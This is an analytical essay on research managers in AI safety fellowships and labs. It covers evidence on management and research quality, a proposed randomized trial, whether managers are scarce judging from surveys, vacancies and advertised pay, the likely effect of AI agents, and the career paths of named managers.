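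The evidence on quality is less direct. In a simple comparison, projects with serendipitous findings received no more citations than others. Murayama and colleagues found a link only after adjusting statistically for researchers' tendency to pursue surprises they already thought were valuable. This adjustment depends on assumptions that are hard to check, including that discussions with visiting researchers affect a paper's citations only by making surprises more likely. Only about 6% of respondents had no management role, and just over a quarter of invited scientists took part.

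Murayama and colleagues also did not measure the managers' skill or knowledge of the research. They acknowledged that a manager who shares the scientists' knowledge might help them pursue an unexpected finding. This matters for fellowships, where managers usually cannot stop a fellow from changing direction but remind fellows of their goals every week. Suppose a fellow testing a lie detector notices the model behaving strangely whenever a prompt mentions a date. If the manager only asks whether the planned experiment is on schedule, the fellow may never look into it. The manager could avoid this by regularly asking whether anything surprising has happened.

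### Studies of how laboratories are run

Researchers have also tried to measure how well individual laboratories are managed. Harvard Business School's project *Managing Scientific Research* adapted a survey of business management and interviewed people from more than 130 laboratories at Harvard Medical School. *Does management matter in scientific laboratories?* (Hillen, 2018), a master's thesis on laboratories at the same school, found that laboratories whose heads used more effective management practices produced more highly cited research. The relationship was stronger in younger laboratories.

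An able scientist might both manage well and do influential research, so better management did not necessarily make the research more influential. The stronger result for younger laboratories is still relevant to fellowships, because new teams may have fewer established routines to rely on.

A larger American project has similar aims. The World Management Survey's *Management in Scientific Labs* describes existing knowledge about how laboratories organize their work as "largely limited to anecdotes". It proposes measuring their practices systematically, but gives no results. Three members of the project's team have surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists on a different question, their career plans after changes to American science funding (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026, *Before the Exodus?*).

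Randomized trials are also possible. Akerlof, Garg and Stegmann (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Management and Leadership Training for PIs*, registered a pilot trial of 400 laboratories. The heads of 200 laboratories, chosen at random by computer, would get three months' access to online management training, and the other heads would get nothing. Akerlof and colleagues planned to survey laboratory members about their career intentions, mental health, working environment and opinion of the head's practices. These outcomes overlap with a research manager's work but do not include research quality.

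### A trial a fellowship could run

A fellowship could compare weekly research management with the older model, in which fellows ask for help when they want it. Both groups would keep their mentors and access to community health staff, so nobody would lack support in a crisis. A program with too few managers for all its fellows could instead assign them by lottery, which would test the effect of having a manager at all.

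The lottery should assign whole mentor groups, after mentors have chosen their fellows. If two fellows with the same mentor were in different conditions, the manager's reports about one could change how the mentor treated both. The program could pair mentor groups of similar size and subject, then toss a coin to decide which group in each pair gets weekly meetings.

The main outcome could be the quality of each fellow's final report. Outside researchers would grade it out of 100 without knowing the fellow's name or group. The midpoint research plan would be a worse choice, because managers help fellows meet its grading criteria and could raise the score without improving the research. The program should also record mentors' hours, fellows' wellbeing and the cost of the managers, and check a year later what fellows have published and whether they have found work. It should name the main outcome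 before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose whichever outcome looks best afterward.

One cohort would probably be too small. Suppose scores typically vary by 10 points (their standard deviation) and the program wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement at the 5% significance level. The usual formula for the number of people in each condition is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 5² ≈ 63

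Fellows with the same mentor tend to get similar results, so each additional fellow in a group provides less new information. With three fellows per mentor and a correlation of 0.2 between their scores, the program needs 1.4 times as many people, or about 88 in each condition. The total of 176 is roughly three cohorts the size of winter 2023–24. To detect a 3-point improvement, the program would need about 490 fellows, or eight such cohorts. The variation and correlation are guesses, which a program could replace with figures from its own past grades.

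Some help would still spread between the two groups. Fellows share an office, so someone without weekly meetings might ask a friend's manager for advice over lunch, and managers might check on fellows in the other group out of sympathy. Both would make weekly management look less useful than it is, so managers should keep a simple record of whom they help and for how long. A finding of no difference wouldn't necessarily mean that managers are useless, because help on request could be enough.

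An outside researcher should analyze the results and commit to publishing them whatever they are. The program could also ask everyone with a manager the same questions MATS asked in 2024. If fellows again report accomplishing 14% more but graders see no difference in their work, future programs will have good reason to give fellows' own estimates less weight.

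## Why research managers are said to be scarce

After a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, 80,000 Hours reported in January 2026 that research management seemed to be a "substantial bottleneck" in technical AI safety. It added that Kidd's views on hiring matched what it was hearing from other leaders, but it did not name them or give any figures. Kidd sees a lot of hiring across the field, but MATS was also hiring and had advertised for senior research managers the month before.

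### Where the claim comes from

MATS has asked employers about their needs twice. In the winter and spring of 2024, it interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts, and sorted the people they wanted into three types:

- **Connectors** develop new ideas about what to research.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and learn from the results.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects, so they multiply what others achieve.

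Research managers are amplifiers, but so are most people who run training programs. Demand for amplifiers therefore includes demand for several other jobs.

In 2024, the need for amplifiers depended on an organization's size. Organizations with fewer than ten staff could usually rely on their founders as managers. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, while frontier labs prioritized iterators. Many interviewees said they wanted something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors". Although they wanted fewer managers than researchers, a missing manager could hold up several other hires. One contributor to the study estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more iterators.

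Anthropic's interpretability team made the strongest claim of scarcity by an employer. Its April 2024 *Circuits Updates* (Olah, Carter et al., 2024) called managers the most important role the team was hiring for and said the team expected management capacity to limit its growth. The team had 17 people and had hired ten during 2023. It was struggling to find a manager who had worked in a research or engineering environment, enjoyed managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about its research.

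In late 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported growing demand for amplifiers, especially in governance and policy, but described the main shortage as one of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. MATS called the results a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

A spring 2026 review of about three years of writing on AI safety hiring also concluded that research managers were particularly hard to find. Its author warned that most of it drew heavily on Kidd and MATS, so it adds little independent support. Anthropic's statement is more independent, but is over two years old.

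### A shortage of supervisors or of managers

Many research managers can't supervise the research itself, which is the mentor's job in a fellowship. The spring 2026 review blurred the distinction between managing and supervising research by giving research managers as an example of the senior researchers the field lacked.

An organization can still ease a shortage of supervisors by hiring research managers. Suppose a senior researcher has 15 hours a week for supervision, and each junior colleague needs five, including 1.5 for planning, chasing approvals and talking about careers. Without help, the senior researcher can supervise three people. If a research manager takes over those 1.5 hours, the senior researcher spends only 3.5 hours on each person and can supervise four. Supervising eight would require a second senior researcher, however many managers the organization hired.

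MATS found that organizations without enough supervisors hire only people who need little guidance. A good research manager might let such an organization take a slightly less independent researcher, but someone would still have to teach that person to choose good research questions. MATS's interviewees called this skill research taste and considered it perhaps the most essential and the hardest to develop. Some larger organizations had enough supervisors but could not grow because of internal limits on headcount, which more research managers would not change.

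### Four proposed causes

80,000 Hours says research managers are scarce partly because the role requires a combination of strong interpersonal skills, management experience and some familiarity with AI safety research. In 2024, MATS found that many people in the wider workforce had an amplifier's skills, and that organizations often successfully hired such people even when they had little background in AI safety. But it also found that too few of them were moving into the field, and that too few technical staff were becoming managers.

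The right mix of skills is rarer for some employers than for others because their requirements differ. MATS considers product managers and coaches, and GovAI prefers research experience but doesn't require it. The Center for AI Safety wants a strong record of published research, which rules out most professional managers.

Anthropic's later advertisement asked for a stronger technical background than its 2024 advertisement, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, did. An employer that can't fill a job often lowers its requirements, so this is some evidence against a worsening shortage at Anthropic. But Anthropic may instead have learned that managers without that background struggled, and accepted a longer search.

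The second proposed cause is that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. This is plausible, and the review of hiring reports argued that the field gives researchers more recognition than leaders, but both claims are based on impressions. GovAI's fellowships attract about 200 applications per place, which shows that many people want to enter AI governance but not how many of them would turn down a management job.

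Training programs may add to the shortage. In a 2025 count, only three of more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships were for people who didn't want to be researchers. Research training can still produce managers eventually. One experienced recruiter argued in reply that a technical person can learn to manage people adequately, but that a career manager with an MBA could not learn enough to set good technical priorities. That argument applies better to a team leader than to a fellowship's research manager.

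Fast growth brings in many junior people before there are enough experienced ones to look after them. GovAI's *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)*, an advertisement from early 2025, described cohorts of about 30, and by 2026 they had grown to 40 to 50. At 15 fellows per manager, a cohort of 30 needs two managers and a cohort of 45 needs three. GovAI has since lowered the expected number of fellows per manager to between 10 and 15, and at 12 each, a cohort of 45 would need about four managers. GovAI could therefore need twice as many managers within two years, even if the number of people who can do the job stays the same.

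The total number of research manager jobs is probably small. The spring 2026 review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships that year. If every fellow had a manager, and each manager supported 6 to 15 fellows in each of two cohorts a year, the programs would need roughly 70 to 210 managers in total. Many programs don't provide managers, so the real number is probably lower. In such a small market, a shortage could start if two or three programs expanded and end if a few dozen new candidates appeared, so Kidd's January assessment could already be out of date.

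### Vacancies and applicants

If managers were very scarce, their jobs would stay open for a long time. Anthropic advertised for an interpretability manager in April 2024, and copies of advertisements for the job appeared on job boards in November 2024, June 2025 and October 2025. By December 11, 2025, Anthropic had changed the advertisement to an expression of interest and added a note that the team had no open research manager positions. The note was still there in April and July 2026, although Anthropic said the team was adding researchers and engineers.

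One position may have stayed empty for those 18 months, or Anthropic may have hired several managers in turn. At one point it wanted two. The team had once named managers as its most important hire, but it no longer had a vacancy for one. It was still collecting names, so it may expect to need more managers later.

Job boards are a poor guide to how long a vacancy lasts. In December 2025, one still listed Anthropic's older advertisement for two managers, with the 2024 salary range. CBAI advertised for someone to start in May 2026. A job board reposted the advertisement in June, and what appears to be the same job was still listed in August. CBAI may have struggled to find anyone, but it was also planning to quadruple its team and referred to "these roles", so it could have filled one position and kept looking.

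CBAI offers $5,000 to anyone who refers a candidate it hires, and the Center for AI Safety offers $1,500 for a research manager. The bonuses suggest that these employers find good candidates hard to reach, but the Center for AI Safety offers the same amount for a senior research scientist.

Other employers advertise often. GovAI sought research managers at least five times between early 2025 and September 2026, including once for Washington. MATS recruited in the autumn of 2025 and 2026 and now accepts applications for future cohorts on a rolling basis. This is weak evidence of scarcity, because growing programs would advertise often even if every search produced several good candidates. GovAI also offers a more junior associate post to promising applicants who aren't ready for the full job. That is better evidence, because it suggests that GovAI doesn't count on finding enough applicants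 who are ready.

None of the advertisements gives the number of applicants, and that number could mislead anyway. An employer with 300 applicants, one of them suitable, has a harder search than one with 40 applicants, eight of them suitable. According to anecdotes, general operations jobs in AI safety attract hundreds of applications but almost nobody who meets the requirements. Employers could settle much of the question of whether research managers are scarce by publishing how many applicants passed the work test, how many rejected an offer, and how many days passed between the advertisement and an accepted offer.

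### What advertised pay shows

Employers competing for scarce staff tend to raise pay. Three employers have advertised similar research manager jobs more than once:

| Employer and place | Earliest | Next | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellowships, London | £65,000–80,000 (early 2025) | £75,000–95,000 (early 2026) | £83,000–105,000 (September 2026) |
| MATS, London | About £62,000–94,000 (May 2025) | £85,000–130,000 (autumn 2025) | £85,000–130,000 (October 2026) |
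| MATS, Berkeley | Not available | $130,000–200,000 (autumn 2025) | $130,000–180,000 (October 2026) |
| Anthropic interpretability, San Francisco | $320,000–485,000 (April 2024) | $340,000–425,000 (June 2025) | $350,000–500,000 (June 2026) |

The employers' own pages confirm all these figures except MATS's for May 2025 and Anthropic's for June 2026, which come from job boards. MATS's London job in May 2025 paid £30 to £45 an hour, so its annual figure in the table is based on 40 hours a week for 52 weeks.

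GovAI's pay is the table's best evidence of a shortage. GovAI advertised much the same job in early 2026 and again seven months later, with a range about 11% higher. The rise from 2025 is harder to interpret, because the 2025 range also covered associates. MATS raised its London range by more than a third when it moved from hourly pay to a salary, as MATS's *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)* shows, but then left it unchanged for a year. The top of its Berkeley range fell by $20,000, although exceptional applicants can still earn $200,000 in a senior post. The maximum for senior managers in London rose from £130,000 to £150,000. These changes don't suggest that MATS was bidding urgently for ordinary research managers in 2026, even though Kidd had described a bottleneck that January.

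Pay also varies a lot by place. In July 2026, Meridian Cambridge offered $82,550 (about £61,000) for a *Senior Technical AI Safety Research Manager* in Cambridge, England. MATS's lowest salary in London, about an hour away by train, is £24,000 higher. CBAI offers $100,000 to $145,000 in Massachusetts, and ERA offered $83,000 to $100,500 for a job it was willing to make remote. Employers that pay this much less may have the most trouble hiring, or enough people may prefer Cambridge or remote work.

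Comparing managers with researchers at the same employer removes some of these differences:

| Employer, 2026 | Research manager | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interpretability | $350,000–500,000 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $170,000–260,000 | $170,000–220,000, or $200,000–250,000 for a senior scientist |
| GovAI | About $112,000–142,000 | $134,500–170,000 |

Most of these figures come from job boards. The GovAI manager's salary is converted at $1.35 to the pound, close to the rate GovAI used early in 2026. GovAI's Research Fellow can be based in Britain or the United States, so that role's higher pay may partly reflect American salaries.

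At Anthropic, maximum pay has risen faster for researchers than for managers. In January 2026, the maximum salary was $560,000 for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability* and $425,000 for a manager. By June, job boards showed maximums of $850,000 for scientists and $500,000 for managers, increases of 52% and 18%. If managers were scarcer, their pay would more likely have risen faster. But the scientist range may cover people at very different levels, including a few exceptionally valuable researchers, and the manager range is for a job with no vacancy.

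The Center for AI Safety pays managers slightly more than research scientists, and a manager's maximum salary is $10,000 higher than a senior scientist's. It also expects its manager to be a senior researcher, so this is a small premium for someone who can do both jobs.

Advertised salaries don't show what anyone accepted, how many people applied or how much equity a company added. Pay can also rise because the whole field is becoming richer, or because an employer wants more experienced people. A nonprofit with a fixed budget may leave a job unfilled instead of raising the salary. Low pay can also cause a shortage, since an interpretability researcher who becomes a manager at Anthropic gives up the chance to earn another $350,000 a year.

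### Whether AI agents will change the need

AI agents can already do much of the work of junior researchers. Some frontier-lab teams told MATS in late 2025 that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to let agents build entire software features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite.

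These are observations about engineers, and no one has measured the effect on the number of research managers. Recent hiring is mixed. MATS was recruiting managers in October 2026 for a January 2027 start, and GovAI was recruiting in September, so agents had not removed the need for managers in fellowships. Anthropic's interpretability team was adding researchers without advertising for managers, but it did not link this to AI.

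80,000 Hours expects organizations to rely increasingly on experienced managers who can check AI output, teach others to use AI tools, and coordinate teams of people and AIs, though its prediction is about mid-career professionals in general, not research managers specifically. The organizations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and to place more value on research taste, strategic judgment, human-facing skills and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organizations also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years.

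More coordination does not necessarily require more research managers. Suppose a team has a research lead, six junior researchers and a manager, who spends nine hours a week on one-to-ones and follow-up. Two years later, the lead works with two researchers and 20 AI agents. At the same rate, the manager spends three hours a week on work with people. The team produces many more experiments, but deciding which to run and whether to believe the results requires a research lead's expertise. A manager who was good at noticing that someone was exhausted but relied on others for technical judgment would have less to do, while one who also understood the experiments might be busier than before.

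AI can also take over parts of a manager's job, such as summarizing meetings, tracking deadlines and commenting on a first draft. A manager with 10 fellows could then support 15, or give the same 10 more time. It is less clear that a fellow would tell an AI agent about a quarrel with their mentor, or that the mentor would change anything because an agent asked.

The number of fellows probably matters more for fellowship managers than any of this. If employers hire fewer junior researchers, programs may admit fewer people or choose more experienced ones who need less help with planning. If programs keep growing and AI agents let each fellow run several projects at once, managers will have more fellows to support and more plans to question.

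The forecasts also have no track record. When a reader asked MATS how well the 2024 findings had held up, the later report's author replied that MATS had not formally checked. The author said the three types still seemed useful, but that labs that had mainly wanted iterators now expected AI to replace many of iterators' skills within a few years. The author suggested looking again in two years.

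## How people become research managers

Research management in AI safety has no standard qualification, and most managers come from other work. Several have described how they made the move, but their accounts don't show how many people tried the same route without success.

### Four routes into MATS

Cameron Holmes studied aerospace engineering, couldn't find a job in Britain's small space industry, and went into financial technology in London. He worked for ten years as a technical product manager, planning what software teams should build, and became a director of product management, according to his profile. That job taught him to plan projects and manage people. Before leaving it, he helped run an internship program, which made him confident that he would suit a fellowship.

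Holmes had much less experience in AI safety. He took an alignment course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety to newcomers, and worked on a technical project for it in the evenings. He applied for ten positions without getting an interview, and spent 18 months exploring the field before he joined MATS in January 2025, taking a substantial pay cut. He had two young daughters, and his family's need for stability ruled out short contracts and work that depended on grants. At MATS, he also had to learn to challenge fellows' plans.

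Daniel Filan already knew the research when he became a research manager. He had done a doctorate in AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and had plenty of practice in asking good questions from interviewing safety researchers for his podcast. During the doctorate, he decided against a research career but found that he enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work. He has not written about what he found difficult, but a research manager is responsible for the progress of several people, while a doctoral student is mostly responsible for their own.

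Avery Griffin was a MATS fellow before managing other fellows. In late 2021, Griffin applied to AI Safety Camp, where small teams do research projects. This led to a grant that let Griffin quit a job and do research full-time before joining MATS. A former fellow knows what the program demands and how anxious people can be at the start. As a manager, Griffin had to follow many projects instead of one and learn to notice what fellows left unsaid.

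Jeffrey Heninger worked on fusion power as a plasma physicist and taught undergraduate physics for several years. He then joined AI Impacts, a research group, and studied how people have influenced the development of past technologies. He places research management somewhere between research and teaching, and he drew on his experience in both. He does not say what he had to learn, but one likely difference from teaching physics is that a manager often supports projects whose answers nobody knows.

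Filan, Griffin and Heninger told their stories in a recruitment post, so they had a reason to choose encouraging details. The MATS staff page covers more people. In November 2026, it listed 28 research managers and senior research managers, at least 11 of whom had doctorates. Most of the rest had worked in engineering, data analysis or policy. One had spent seven years analyzing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, and another had been an American diplomat for a decade. Only one biography mentions a MATS fellowship, so Griffin's route may be unusual, though short biographies leave a lot out.

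80,000 Hours suggests the job to executive coaches, among others. Three of the 28 managers mention having worked as coaches, and all three had also been engineers or earned a doctorate. MATS may prefer coaches with such a background, or few coaches without one may have applied.

### What employers ask for

Fellowship programs accept research managers with many kinds of experience, but employers hiring a manager for permanent research staff usually want someone who has already managed a technical team.

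| Job | Management experience | Research or technical experience |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, research manager | Counts toward the required 2–5 years, but so do other kinds of work | Also counts, but is not compulsory |
| GovAI, fellowships | No set amount; strong project management and a "coaching mindset" | Preferred |
| Principles of Intelligence, PIBBSS Fellowship | Has supported researchers day to day, in any role | Enough machine learning to support technical projects |
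| MATS, senior research manager | At least 3 years | At least 2 years in a technical industry |
| AI Security Institute, alignment | Has managed strong research or engineering teams | Hands-on work with language models, broad knowledge of alignment |
| Anthropic, interpretability | At least 2–5 years, with a record of leading highly technical teams | Background in machine learning or a related field |

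Someone with a year of research experience and another year of mentoring students could meet MATS's minimum without having managed an employee. The same person would fall well short of what Anthropic wants, which also includes experience evaluating performance and hiring technical staff.

The AI Security Institute presented its list more flexibly, telling applicants they might be a good fit if they had some of the qualities on it. Holmes, who later joined the team, had managed people for years and had supported interpretability research at MATS, but his profile mentions no earlier job in machine learning.

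Fellowship programs often test applicants directly. GovAI asks for a written application, followed by a paid remote work test, interviews and reference checks. Principles of Intelligence starts with an application and a short call, then pays candidates to spend a day working remotely with the team and completing assessments. One or two more interviews and reference checks follow. These tests let people without the usual job titles show that they can do the work.

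Anthropic's advertisement does not describe its selection process. A work test would reveal little about how someone handles a year of performance reviews, so a lab has good reason to rely on a candidate's record and references.

Personal connections also help people get hired. In 2026, two people trying to enter the field collected views from senior staff at AI safety organizations through seven interviews and one written response. They concluded that knowing someone was the most reliable way into operations and management jobs. Organizations also recruited research managers from their former fellows. The sample was small and included few technical organizations, but the findings suggest that an outsider who does well on a work test may still be competing with someone the employer already knows.

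### From a fellowship to a lab

There is no public record of anyone moving from managing fellows to managing a safety team at a frontier lab. Henry Sleight has come close. In *Hi, I'm Henry!*, he describes leading a 30-person MATS program in London and then managing the Anthropic Fellows Program, where he supervised more than 15 projects at once. He worked closely with Anthropic's researchers, but Constellation employed him, and he does not mention being responsible for the performance or pay of Anthropic's staff.

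Labs publish few biographies of their managers, so someone could have moved from coaching fellows to managing at a lab without public notice. Labs' requirements make that move difficult, because coaching fellows gives a manager no practice in deciding raises or hiring engineers. A senior manager at MATS would be a stronger candidate, having managed employees and helped with hiring.

Holmes's move to the AI Security Institute shows that a fellowship manager can go on to a permanent team of scientists. But he also had a decade of experience in industry, so his case is weak evidence about the prospects of someone who has only managed in fellowships.

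### Low-cost ways to test fit

Several part-time roles let people find out whether they enjoy helping researchers before they leave another job.

The London practitioner who prefers the title "research coach" recommends mentoring in Algoverse's research program before becoming a research manager. Mentors manage people and projects, and give feedback on participants' conference submissions. Algoverse gives them initial training and a detailed guide, and checks in with them weekly. Mentoring can also help people learn whether they enjoy the meetings or would rather run the experiments themselves.

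Teaching assistants at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, lead sessions on subjects from technical methods to governance, help with planning, and give career advice. Those at ARENA, a technical training program, help people who are stuck, usually on exercises with known solutions. Neither job shows whether someone can follow an uncertain project for three months.

Leading an AI Safety Camp project is closer to research management, but the leader also helps direct the research. Someone who loved it might have loved choosing the experiments, which a research manager leaves to others. Managing an intern in an existing job is a useful comparison, because the manager can see whether helping people is still satisfying when the work is unrelated to AI.

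The practitioner warned that these suggestions reflect one person's experience, but they resemble what other managers did. Seven of the 28 managers on MATS's staff page mention studying, teaching or working on a project with BlueDot, AI Safety Camp or ML4Good. Chris Ackerman, for example, spent 12 years as a researcher at Google, then taught BlueDot courses and mentored in SPAR, a part-time research program, before joining MATS, according to his MATS profile. These activities may have helped these people get hired, or may attract people who would have been good candidates anyway.

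The London practitioner thought MATS's selection process gave applicants a good idea of the job. MATS did not offer this person a position at first, but did three months later.

Both sides learn much more from a short contract. Principles of Intelligence describes its research manager post for the 2026–27 PIBBSS Fellowship as a trial for full-time employment. The contract is half-time during preparation, full-time while the fellows are in Cape Town, and half-time during the final evaluation. This amounts to 4.5 to 5 months of full-time work at $6,000 to $9,000 a month, or $27,000 to $45,000 in total, with accommodation provided during the fellowship. Someone between jobs gives up little by taking the trial, but someone with Holmes's family responsibilities would have to give up a steady salary and live abroad for about three months, with no guarantee of a job afterward.

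### A contract as a step in a research career

In May 2026, a researcher who had recently managed six groups in MARS, another research program, argued that a management contract could also help people who want to remain researchers. The researcher focused on people who have done some technical AI safety research but have not yet found a full-time job, and compared three months as a contract research manager with three months as a fellowship participant.

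The manager in this comparison supports five groups, each with one mentor and three or four participants. Over three months, the manager sees how five mentors work, how different teams get along, and which mistakes recur. A researcher would need more than a year to take part in five such projects. The manager also practices setting priorities, dividing up work and maintaining morale, skills that a future research lead needs.

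The job also introduces the manager to five established researchers, who can write recommendations, and 15 to 20 newer ones, some of whom will later work at AI safety organizations. The author thought that managing five teams, three of which got papers into a conference or its workshops, would strengthen an application for a senior job or a grant.

The author admitted that the comparison was one-sided. It covers the participant's advantages only briefly, "partially strawmanning" that option, and leaves out internships and independent research. A participant learns one subject in depth and may impress a mentor who has a job to offer. A research manager makes no progress on their own research agenda, may lose momentum on existing projects, and may find managing people emotionally draining.

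The author thought that someone who has never published a first-author paper at a major machine learning conference should probably do so before trying management. A researcher who already has several may gain more from three months of management than from another paper.

The claim that managers learn from five groups at once is plausible, but they see each group mainly through meetings, so they may learn why a team missed its deadline without understanding why its experiment failed. The author's career is also inconclusive. After the MARS contract, the author became a researcher on the PIBBSS Fellowship and was considering a permanent move into management.

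Sleight, who was recruiting program managers at the time, wrote in *Hiring* that a research program manager's job was the kind of role that had helped him break into AI safety research. He has contributed to papers on jailbreaks, sabotage and models' character traits.

Trying management can also change what a person wants. One machine learning researcher became co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in 2024, planning to return to research after a year. They found they enjoyed parts of running projects and teams more than research, and stayed in that kind of work.

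### What research managers do next

Some managers are promoted to lead other managers. Holmes became a senior research manager during his first year at MATS, and MATS's profile of Jeffrey Heninger now lists him with the same title.

Others take on more responsibility for running the program. Cory Kendrick and Nate Delaney-Busch were research managers when MATS profiled them in *Cory Kendrick* and *Nate Delaney-Busch*. Kendrick is now chief of staff, and Delaney-Busch is interim scientific director. A former senior manager in London leads the residency program. All three had substantial careers before MATS. Kendrick had spent a decade building and leading research teams at Uber, Delaney-Busch had worked as a data scientist at medical startups, and the residency leader is also a professor of AI. Their time as research managers may have helped, but they were already well qualified for senior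 jobs.

A manager can also build a career by moving between programs. According to Constellation's staff page, Morgan Simpson was a research manager at ERA and a senior research manager at Pivotal, and now leads the design of research management across the programs that Constellation supports. Holmes chose government instead, and people also move from government into these programs. One of MATS's extension program managers previously ran a grant program for the AI Security Institute's alignment team.

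Filan returned to technical work. METR's profile *Daniel Filan* lists him as a member of technical staff working on risk assessment at METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. His case shows that becoming a research manager doesn't have to end a technical career, at least for someone who already has a doctorate in AI.

These examples don't show what usually happens, because they come from biographies that employers publish of their own staff. Someone who managed one cohort, disliked it and left the field would not appear in them. No program has published how long its research managers stay or what all of them do afterward.

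### When the move does not work

Published accounts of failed moves into research management are also missing. The nearest evidence concerns experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety in any role. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 such professionals and with seven leaders and recruiting specialists. Thirteen of the professionals, who had 15 years of experience on average, described the move as the most complicated career change they had made.

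One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests. Another heard they should build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Many candidates received little or no feedback, so they could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time. Most of the professionals came forward after an article about hiring problems, so people who found jobs easily are probably underrepresented among them.

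Employers also found hiring difficult. One received 670 applications for a special projects position. Another found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did well by setting priorities and showing good judgment. A rejected product manager may therefore have lost to a better candidate or never had a chance to show their ability.

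One participant in the earlier interviews with organizations described researchers who had become managers out of a sense of duty, although the work did not particularly suit them. They were learning on the job how to lead people, with help from outside courses and AI tools.
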